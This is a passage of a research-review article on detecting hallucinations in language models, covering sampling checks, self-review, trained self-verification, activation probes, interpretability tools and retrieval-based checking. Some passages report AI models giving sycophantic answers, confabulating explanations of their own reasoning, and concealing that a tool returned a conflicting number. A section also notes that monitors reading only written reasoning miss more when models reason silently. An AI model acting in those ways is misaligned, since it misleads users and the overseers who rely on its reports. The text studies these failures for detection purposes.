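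The test where Kalai and colleagues withheld a reply if two answers disagreed provides indirect evidence from a stronger model, GPT-5. If the accuracy and the penalised score they reported describe the same answers, wrong answers fell from about 44 percent of the questions to about 14 percent. That would mean the check removed roughly two-thirds of the errors, and the model gave the same wrong answer twice for the other third.

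### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training seems to make repeated errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Each model answered about 22,000 factual questions, and the researchers counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models gave between 38 and 104 of these confident errors, while the post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

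Confident correct answers also became more common, but by much less. By the paper's counts, fewer than 4 percent of the base models' confident answers were wrong, compared with 11 to 26 percent for the post-trained models. If a filter accepts every confident answer, a much larger share of the answers it accepts will therefore be wrong after post-training.

The researchers then sampled ten more answers to every question that had produced a confident error. The post-trained models kept repeating the same invented answer in 68.4 percent of cases. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 on the base models and only 0.51 on the post-trained ones. The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues measured, because they also used post-trained chat models. It comes from an analysis of confident errors, so it may mostly reflect those and is weaker evidence about errors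 in general.

*The Alignment Paradox* traces much of the increase to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The usual training formula rewards a wider gap between the two, however wide it already is, so training can widen the gap by making one answer far more probable even when the model doesn't know the fact in question. Capping the gap reduced confident errors by up to 35 percent in one model during long training.

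The paper attributes most of the effect to changed weights rather than to the chat format that post-trained models normally use. But the format also seems to matter a good deal. In the paper's counts, removing it cut confident errors by 47 to 83 percent in three models, though they still made 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions.

Sampling does little about confident errors. On one Llama model, taking ten samples and voting removed 6.8 percent of them while keeping 97 percent of the correct answers.

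### A second model as reviewer

Different models often make different consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The Llama model might still fail to catch some of Qwen's other errors, because it could give a different wrong answer or accept Qwen's answer when shown it. It is also five times larger, so it has probably learned more facts, and two models of similar size might share more errors.

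The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose is the bottom row of the table. The operator feeds the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and a probe reads the second model's activations as it processes them. The final score combines this probe with one on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The second model's weight, λ, is between 0 and 1 and is chosen by testing on separate questions. For science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on its own activations reached an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama instead raised it to 0.879. When the second model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the best λ was 1, so the first model's activations added nothing.

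Using probes requires the second model to read the answer once, while comparing samples from two models requires 10 to 20 extra answers. But training the probes requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and running them requires access to activations, which commercial services usually don't provide. An operator without that access can ask a second model the same question, without showing it the first answer, and compare the two replies.

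Letting models discuss their answers works less well than using the same computation to sample answers independently. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems. The debate got 83.0 percent right after nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent samples got 88.2 percent. Once the copies read each other's answers, their errors are no longer independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

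Groups of different models have this problem too. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six models read each other's answers over five rounds. Unsupported claims spread with an amplification factor of 1.34, which a defence that included external verification lowered to 1.08.

### Asking whether an answer is true

The simplest review method, *P(True)*, gives the model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "true". Farquhar and colleagues used a stronger version that also shows the model its other sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. This version's average AUROC was 0.698, below semantic entropy's 0.790, although it improved with model size.

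The order is reversed for self-consistent errors, where Tan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 for a plain version of P(True) and 0.36 to 0.54 for semantic entropy. The P(True) scores aren't good, but they suggest that asking the model directly can catch some errors that sampling can't. A model that always writes the same wrong answer may still give "true" a lower probability for that answer than for a correct one.

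Asking a model to reason first makes a large difference. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had several models rewrite 26,803 true sentences, then change one key phrase in each to make a plausible false version. For example, a sentence about a musician from Scotland became one about a musician from Ireland. The models then judged their own sentences. GPT-3.5 caught 21.9 percent of the false ones when it answered yes or no directly, and 58.2 percent when it first reasoned step by step. The share of true sentences it wrongly flagged, calculated from the published precision figures, rose from about 4 percent to about 11 percent.

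With this step-by-step method, GPT-3.5 caught more than 80 percent of false sentences about geography and companies but less than 40 percent of those about people and entertainment. It also caught fewer false sentences about obscure subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Self-review therefore tends to fail on the subjects where a model is most likely to guess. Detection rates may be lower for real confabulations, because the models in this test wrote the false sentences on request with the true sentence in front of them, while a model that confabulates on its own has often never learned the truth.

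### Hiding the draft from the reviewer

A model that can see its draft tends to generate text that supports it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models almost always began with "Yes" or "No", before any working. GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime and supported this with 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.

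Zhang and colleagues then took the false claims out of the explanations and asked about each one in a new session. GPT-4 identified 87 percent of its own false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT identified 67 percent. When GPT-4 wrote the explanation, its wrong answer, "No", was already in the context. Language models are trained to continue their context coherently, and the most coherent continuation of a wrong answer is a false reason for it. A new session doesn't contain the wrong answer, so nothing in the context favours the false reason.

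One weakness of the recognition figures is that every claim in the second session was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often the models rejected true claims in the same setting.

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) turn this observation into a four-step procedure called chain-of-verification. A single model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the draft's facts, answers those questions and then rewrites the draft using the answers. In the *factored* version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft or the other answers.

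In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. It then answered the check question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" with Chicago, and left her out of the final list.

In biographies written by Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, an automatic fact-checker rated 55.9 percent of the facts in the plain drafts as supported. The share rose to 60.8 percent when the model answered the check questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7 percent when it answered them without the draft. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft, one at a time, raised it to 71.4 percent. The average biography also shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. This works out to a change from roughly nine supported and seven unsupported facts to roughly nine supported and four unsupported.

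The method removed more correct content from lists of people born in a given city. The best version reduced wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also reduced correct names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of about a third.

Only about 17 percent of the names in the plain drafts of these lists were correct, yet the model answered about 70 percent of the individual check questions correctly. To write a list, the model has to find people who fit a description, and famous names come up whether they fit or not. A check question only requires it to recall one person's birthplace.

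Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. On a harder set of lists, 22 percent of the names in the final answer were correct with open questions, compared with 19 percent with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tends to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it is right. So "Does this 2019 article report the load figures?" is a poor check on the invented journal article in the traffic note. Asking "Who wrote it, and what did it measure?" several times in new sessions is more likely to produce conflicting answers.

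Chain-of-verification hides the draft while the model answers check questions, which removes errors that the draft caused. A self-consistent error, which the model would make even without the draft, usually survives because the same model answers the check question. For very rare facts, a system that searched the web did better than chain-of-verification.

### Revising without outside feedback

Many early systems simply told the model to find problems with its answer and improve it. This is harder than it sounds, because the model has to leave correct answers alone. If a share *a* of the first answers is correct, the review fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the correct ones, then accuracy changes by

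(1 − a) × f − a × s

The review helps only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where f is the share of wrong answers the model fixes, s is the share of correct answers it spoils, and a is its initial accuracy. This threshold rises with initial accuracy. A model that starts at 75.9 percent needs f to be more than three times s, and one that starts at 95.5 percent needs it to be more than 21 times s.

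In 2023 the models fell short of this. Huang, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy before review and after two rounds of it, with no outside information:

| Model | Questions | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
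| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | School mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The GPT-4 and Llama results come from samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4's first drop of four points in mathematics amounts to eight questions. But scores fell for every model. GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a correct one than to fix a wrong one.

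Earlier studies had reported large improvements from the same kind of review. Huang, Chen and colleagues showed that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a correct answer. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. Those questions have five options, and guessing at random among the untried ones would have raised it to about 88 percent in two rounds. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from the answer key.

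The wording of the review also mattered. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected that "find problems with your answer" implies that there are problems. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly says that a snake in tall grass would be in a field, then switches to a tropical forest after receiving that instruction. With a neutral prompt and no randomness in sampling, accuracy on common-sense questions no longer collapsed. It went from 75.92 to 76.00 percent, or to 76.49 percent when the model gave its reasons before its verdict. On a set of 1,221 questions, those gains amount to one and seven more correct answers, respectively.

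The objection explains the worst result in the table but doesn't show that self-review improves answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues also tried a neutral prompt, in which the answer was described as possibly correct or incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo still lost a little accuracy with it, and Llama 2's results in the table come from that prompt. Recent practice is more careful, though. The reviewer's prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) forbids assuming that the answer is right or wrong, allows only objections that name a specific mistake, and doesn't let the reviewer write a new answer. Keeping the review separate from the rewriting also lets an operator use the review only as a warning.

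Kamoi and colleagues, who surveyed the research up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that a model can correct its own answers to general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks that break into parts that are easy to check separately, such as the list tasks in the chain-of-verification experiments. The researchers attributed the difficulty to feedback, since models can often use good criticism but seldom produce it. Self-correction worked when the model received reliable feedback from outside, for example from a program that runs its code. It also worked when developers had trained the model for it on a large scale.

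The problem persists in newer small models. In *The Alignment Paradox*, a second turn of self-review on Llama 3 8B removed 4.9 percent of the confident errors and kept only 81.4 percent of the correct answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 1.9 percent of the correct answers.

### Models trained to verify themselves

Training can make the review more selective. In *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026), a model first answers a trivia question. A stronger model writes a check question about that answer. The first model answers the check question without seeing its earlier reply, then answers the original question again with the check in view. A judge compares the first model's two answers to the original question. If they conflict, the worked example ends with the model declining to answer.

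The model then trains on thousands of such examples. Some steps in them include false statements, and the training skips those steps so that the model doesn't learn the wrong answers. After training, the model carries out the whole procedure by itself before it replies. The table compares the trained model with the original model and with a sampling check that declines to answer when the samples disagree. The figures are percentages of all questions, and the model declined to answer the rest.

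| Method | Gemma 2 9B: right | Gemma 2 9B: wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 77.0 | 22.0 | 79.9 | 14.8 |
| Decline when samples disagree | 74.0 | 11.3 | 58.4 | 2.1 |
| Trained self-verification | 74.3 | 9.7 | 75.0 | 10.1 |

On Gemma, the trained check removed slightly more errors than sampling and lost slightly fewer correct answers. On Llama, sampling removed far more errors than the trained check, but it also lost correct answers to more than a fifth of the questions. Which method is better on Llama depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

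Altinisik and colleagues kept a training example only if a correct first answer passed the check or a wrong one failed it. They discarded wrong answers that passed, to avoid training the model on conflicting examples. The discarded answers include the self-consistent errors, so the model gets no training in rejecting them.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model trained only to judge its own solutions also became better at producing them. A program supplies the reward by comparing each output with a reference answer. As with a probe, the outside information enters only during training.

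Today's reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and part of it is self-review. The snowballing experiments suggest why this helps. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, the errors on one set of questions disappeared, and the error rate on prime numbers fell to 10 percent or less. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its working nearly always contained a false claim of the snowballing kind. A mistake early in the working can lead to further false claims, just as a mistaken "No" at the start can.

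More review isn't always better, either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models. Hard questions may cause both, so the length itself may not be what lowers accuracy. *AhaPro* (November 2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, still describes self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable. It also separates two failures that can occur after a model notices a conflict in its reasoning. The model may fail to find a better answer, or it may find one and not adopt it. In the second case, an operator who reads only the final answer won't see that the reasoning contained a better one.

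The counts of confident errors and the results for trained self-verification come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. An operator of a larger model can measure its confident errors by collecting questions with known answers from their own field, sampling ten answers to each, and counting the questions that get the same wrong answer every time. If there are none in 300 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

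## Reading the model's activations

A third kind of internal check reads the model's activations. Unlike sampling and self-review, it doesn't need the model to write more text. It runs during the first draft, so it can flag an invented name while the model is still writing the sentence.

### How a linear probe works

When a language model processes a token, it turns the token into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network then adjusts that list. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. A linear probe takes the list at one layer and computes a score:

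p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Adding b gives z, which the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, then z = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the score is about 0.65.

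Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model's own weights, until the score is high for examples labelled as fabricated and low for sound ones. The score depends only on how far the activations lie along w, so researchers call w a *direction*, or a *truth direction* when the labels are "true" and "false".

Probes take little compute to run. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested probes far larger than a linear probe on a 7-billion-parameter model. Each took less than 7 milliseconds per answer, while the model took more than four seconds to write the answer.

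### Training a probe to spot invented names

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe that scores every token of a long answer as the model writes it. They focused on *entities*, such as names, dates and citations, because it is usually clear at which token an entity starts and ends. They trained the probe in four steps:

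1. A model wrote thousands of long answers about specialist topics, famous people and court cases, some of them with references. The prompts asked for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible, which encourages fabrication.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model with web search, picked out each entity, looked for evidence and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted both of the last two as fabricated.
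3. Every token in an entity took that entity's label.
4. The probe learned to predict the labels from the activations at a layer about 95 percent of the way through the network.

The third step causes a difficulty. If the model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, perhaps only the last token contains the error, but all of them have the label "fabricated". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

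loss = (1 − ω) × token penalties + ω × entity penalties

Each penalty is −ln p for fabricated content and −ln(1 − p) for sound content, so it grows quickly when the probe is confidently wrong. The entity penalty uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then concentrates on the one in each entity that most clearly indicates an error.

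They also trained a stronger version with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. Adapters help the probe but can change what the model writes. Penalizing departures from the original model's output kept that change very small and weakened detection only slightly.

The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, with semantic entropy as the baseline. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the recall when the check flags 10 percent of sound items.

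| Text | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71; 39% | 0.87; 65% | 0.90; 72% |
| Long medical answers, a subject outside the training data | 0.60; 26% | 0.87; 65% | 0.91; 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81; 55% | 0.95; 86% | 0.98; 95% |
| Worked mathematics solutions | 0.79; 40% | 0.86; 69% | 0.88; 65% |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers, where semantic entropy has to be adapted because it was designed for short ones. The advantage can disappear on trivia. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of next-token uncertainty reached 0.94, and the linear probe reached 0.92.

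A recall of about 70 percent is also the biggest problem in long answers. Suppose a report contains 100 names, dates and citations, and 10 of them are fabricated. The probe with adapters would flag about 7 of the fabrications and miss the other 3. It would also flag about 9 of the 90 correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

### How good the labels are

These figures measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors. To estimate the error rate, the researchers planted 904 known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and had Claude label the passages. Claude found 729 of the errors (80.6 percent) and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. In a separate check, a human annotator agreed with 84 percent of 50 sampled labels.

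A 15.8 percent false positive rate matters a good deal when most entities are real. If 20 of every 100 entities were fabricated, the labelling would mark about 16 of them as fabricated, along with about 13 of the 80 real ones. Nearly half of the examples labelled "fabricated" in the training data would then be real. The actual proportion could be quite different, since altered Wikipedia text isn't the same as a model's own answers.

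Random labelling mistakes make a probe look worse than it is, because the test marks some of its correct verdicts as wrong. Systematic mistakes can make it look better. Counting "Insufficient Information" as fabricated gives a real but obscure person, about whom the search found nothing, the same label as an invented one. A probe can score well on such cases by learning to recognise obscurity. An operator whose work involves many obscure but real names, such as local officials or minor roads, should expect more false alarms than the table suggests.

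### Stopping an answer partway

Because the probe scores each token immediately, software can stop the model before it finishes a confabulated answer. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token's score rose above a threshold, the software stopped the answer and returned "I don't know" instead.

Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 percent of the questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Lowering the threshold made the model answer fewer questions and raised its accuracy on the ones it answered. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which would take them from fewer than 240 per 1,000 questions to fewer than 120.

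Obeso and colleagues call this trade-off impractical for real use. By comparison, the safeguard that withholds a reply when two samples disagree removed about a seventh of GPT-5's correct answers. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, though, so this doesn't show that the sampling check is better.

### Familiar names and the decision to answer

A probe's score shows that activations differ between fabricated and correct names, but not why. One likely reason is that models represent whether a name is familiar. Obeso and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Ferrando and colleagues and one by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, that found directions in the activations corresponding to whether an entity is familiar to the model. These directions also help determine whether the model attempts an answer. In the Anthropic study, the model declined questions about a name by default, and features for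 known names suppressed this default.

This mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. A model may have seen a well-known engineer's name thousands of times without learning what that engineer published in 2019. If the familiar name suppresses the tendency to decline, the model has to make up a title. The invented journal article in the traffic note could have arisen this way, especially if the journal is real.

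In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder studied cases where a model invents facts about unknown entities. They found activation directions associated with this behaviour, and pushing the activations along them changed the model's responses.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the decision to answer more directly, in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no known answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model wrote its first token, they computed

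Δ = (score of the best token that begins an answer) − (score of the best token that begins a refusal)

A positive Δ means the model leans toward answering. In one example, a 4-billion-parameter model had a Δ of 3.25 on an unanswerable question. The scores are logarithmic, so the model was about 26 times as likely to begin with the answer token as with the refusal token. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

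To find which parts of the network produce Δ, Nguyen and colleagues put a dial on each part. They tuned the dials so that the model would answer answerable questions and decline the others, first with pressure to turn every dial up and then with pressure to turn every dial down. Most dials moved with the pressure. The parts whose dials resisted it, a median of 5.2 percent, make up the circuit. Parts in earlier layers pushed the model toward answering, and parts in later layers pushed it toward declining, but often too weakly. On average, 27 percent of unanswerable questions still had a positive Δ.

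Multiplying the late signals by as much as 1,000 left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged. But a small classifier trained on the circuit's activations made the right choice between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did, and it wrongly declined 2.5 times less often. The activations therefore held useful information that was partly lost in the model's own decision, and a probe is worth adding only when this is true.

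These experiments used unanswerable questions, but a question about a real article can in principle be answered. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separated factual errors by whether the model could give the right answer when asked directly. Pushing the activations toward correct answers removed up to 22 percent of the errors where the model had the answer, and less than 8 percent of the others. The paper also found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they have the right one. General methods for reducing hallucinations did especially badly on these high-certainty errors, and a probe trained on such errors did somewhat better.

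A misconception learned from the training text is even harder to detect. The model has stored the wrong fact in place of the right one, so its activations may contain no conflict for a probe to find. That would help explain why probes in Tan and colleagues' tests did worse on errors that the model always repeats.

### Whether probes read truth

Some of the evidence suggests that truth has a very simple signature. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models of about 7 billion parameters matched examples of factual and hallucinated text. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference:

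δ = (average for hallucinated text) − (average for factual text)

Scoring each text only by its position along δ gave an AUROC of 0.834, and a linear probe using all the activations reached 0.952. Removing δ from the activations reduced the AUROC to 0.499, about the same as guessing. Twelve more elaborate probe designs did no better than the linear one. Answer length alone reached at most 0.61, so the probe wasn't just measuring length.

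But δ pointed in unrelated directions in different datasets. Each dataset had its own simple signal, so a probe fitted to one would have little signal to use in another. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to matched examples that the researchers supply, which are easier to separate than text a model writes by itself.

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that many probes fail on new datasets because they learn shortcuts. If wrong answers in the training data tend to be longer, a probe can succeed there by detecting length. The researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether that word was the right verdict. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so length and style alone could not predict whether the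 verdict was right.

The new probes were trained only on trivia, with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set of questions, and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third set about obscure subjects. Conventional probes did worse in five of the six comparisons, although they had beaten the new ones on the original trivia for two of the three models. Some of the signal for correctness therefore carries over, but 0.57 is barely better than guessing. A probe's score on its own benchmark is also a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere.

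Bhandari and colleagues found that a small neural network beats a linear probe, but Lee and colleagues did not. The two groups used different tasks, so both could be right.

**Negation.** A probe can also learn the wrong property and still appear to work perfectly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onward, the probes separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. When the researchers tested the probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning the probes ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. A probe that had learned only whether the city and country belong together would produce this result.

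Probes at middle layers handled both kinds of sentence, but for arithmetic and for sentences that require counting cities, a usable signal appeared only in later layers. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction the probe learned, and could help the probe work on other factual statements. An operator who changes the prompt should therefore test the probe again.

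*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others, but it failed on *sycophantic* answers, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion.

To collect such answers, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise, perhaps a doctorate from Berkeley, and preferred a particular answer. They paired cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it didn't. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55. So if a client insists that a bridge opened in 1934 and the assistant agrees, an ordinary truth probe will probably miss the error, even if the model tells everyone else 1932.

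A similar failure occurred when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on those examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. It had apparently learned something closer to what the user expected than to what was true.

A single probe trained on all of these cases did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on a narrow set finds a blend of them. Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

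**Relational errors.** Obeso and colleagues' probe looks for invented entities, but many errors connect real ones wrongly. If the traffic note cites a real article for load figures that the article doesn't contain, every name in the sentence is still real. Similarly, the traffic counter exists even if the assistant falsely claims to have checked it. Obeso and colleagues list relational errors as their method's main conceptual limit. Their labels sometimes cover whole phrases, and the result on mathematics suggests that the probe detects more than invented names, but Obeso and colleagues don't report how many relational errors it catches.

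The probes also worked on text written by a different model, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. The model being read had made no guesses in that case, so the probes can't rely on the writing model's uncertainty and must be picking up how the reading model processes the text. They did better with larger reading models and worse on text from larger writing models, as one would expect if the signal depends on what the reading model has learned.

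This evidence supports using a probe to detect the kinds of error in its training set, but not to measure truth in general. An operator who wants to catch sycophantic answers or misattributed figures needs labelled examples of each, and needs to test the probe on them separately.

### When a model describes its own processing

A claim such as "I worked this out by adding the tens first" is unusual because it is about the model's own activations. There is no external record of how a network computed a sum, so reading the activations is the most direct way to check the claim.

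*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This explanation was confabulated. The training text contains many explanations of the school method but no descriptions of Claude's pathways.

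*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), a paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, gives four conditions for treating such a report as real introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This influence must act inside the network and not through text the model has already written, because an outsider could draw conclusions from that text too. The model must also have an internal representation of being in that state, and not merely be pushed by the state into producing certain words.

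The second condition is grounding, applied to claims about the model itself. The model's explanation of the sum fails the first condition and almost certainly fails the second, because the model would probably have described carrying the 1 regardless of what its network had done.

Researchers can test a model's self-reports by adding the activations for a chosen concept while the model is running and asking what it notices. Because they chose the concept, they can check the answer. Models can sometimes name the concept, but an operator can't assume that an ordinary self-report such as "I considered both sources and preferred the second" is as reliable.

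### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question that its designers chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that produces an open-ended description instead. One copy of the language model turns a list of activations into a short text. A second copy sees only that text and tries to rebuild the original list. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, because, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes and so nobody can check the description directly. The quality of the reconstruction is

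FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average)

where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would have wrongly assumed that the number came from the tool. The descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. A separate method, which traces how activations influence one another, supported this account.

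The tool also helped explain why early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

But the descriptions themselves contain confabulated content. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 tool's claims about the text it was reading were accurate 64 percent of the time for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often right, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means.

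Those percentages cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. There is little reason to assume that claims about what the model was "thinking", which can't be checked this way, are more accurate.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the tool's claims are true either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before the main training, the tool normally learns from another model's sensible guesses about what the activations contain. The experimenters replaced these with deliberately false ones. The resulting tool reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, plausible claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during the main training. One possible reason for the similar FVE scores is that both versions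 usually quote the last token of the text correctly, which may be enough to rebuild most of the activations.

The experiment shows that a high reconstruction score is no evidence that any particular sentence in a description is true. Such descriptions may still be useful, because Anthropic's much larger tool is clearly better than the one tested.

Anthropic nevertheless relies on these methods more than it used to. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its working, so a monitor that reads only the written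 reasoning will miss more.

Turning activations into text has been one of the more successful approaches, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on it. The team still considers these tools too unreliable to be a primary defence. The monitoring work also focuses mainly on misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention, such as trying to mislead a grader, so an operator who wants to catch invented citations would have to measure separately how well such a monitor finds them.

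## Checking claims against retrieved documents

A retrieved document can expose an error that a model repeats consistently, which internal checks often miss. If a model always gives 1934 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, a 1932 newspaper report of the opening is enough to show the mistake.

Systems can retrieve documents before or after the model writes. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches first and adds the passages it finds to the model's context before the model answers. This makes a sound answer more likely, but it doesn't check what the model wrote. The model can still misread a passage, add details from memory or ignore the passages entirely. In *fact verification*, the model writes first, and software then looks for evidence about each claim.

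A practical advantage of searching after the draft is that the query can include the answer. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, compared queries with and without the answer on short factual questions. Adding the answer improved detection in 9 of 12 comparisons when a language model was the judge, but in only 6 of 12 when the judge was a smaller classifier. A query that contains a wrong answer may also bring up pages about that answer, which could explain why the benefit isn't larger.

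Even if an assistant retrieved documents before writing, its draft still needs to be checked afterwards, ideally with a new search. Comparing the draft with the passages it came from tests only whether the assistant was faithful to them.

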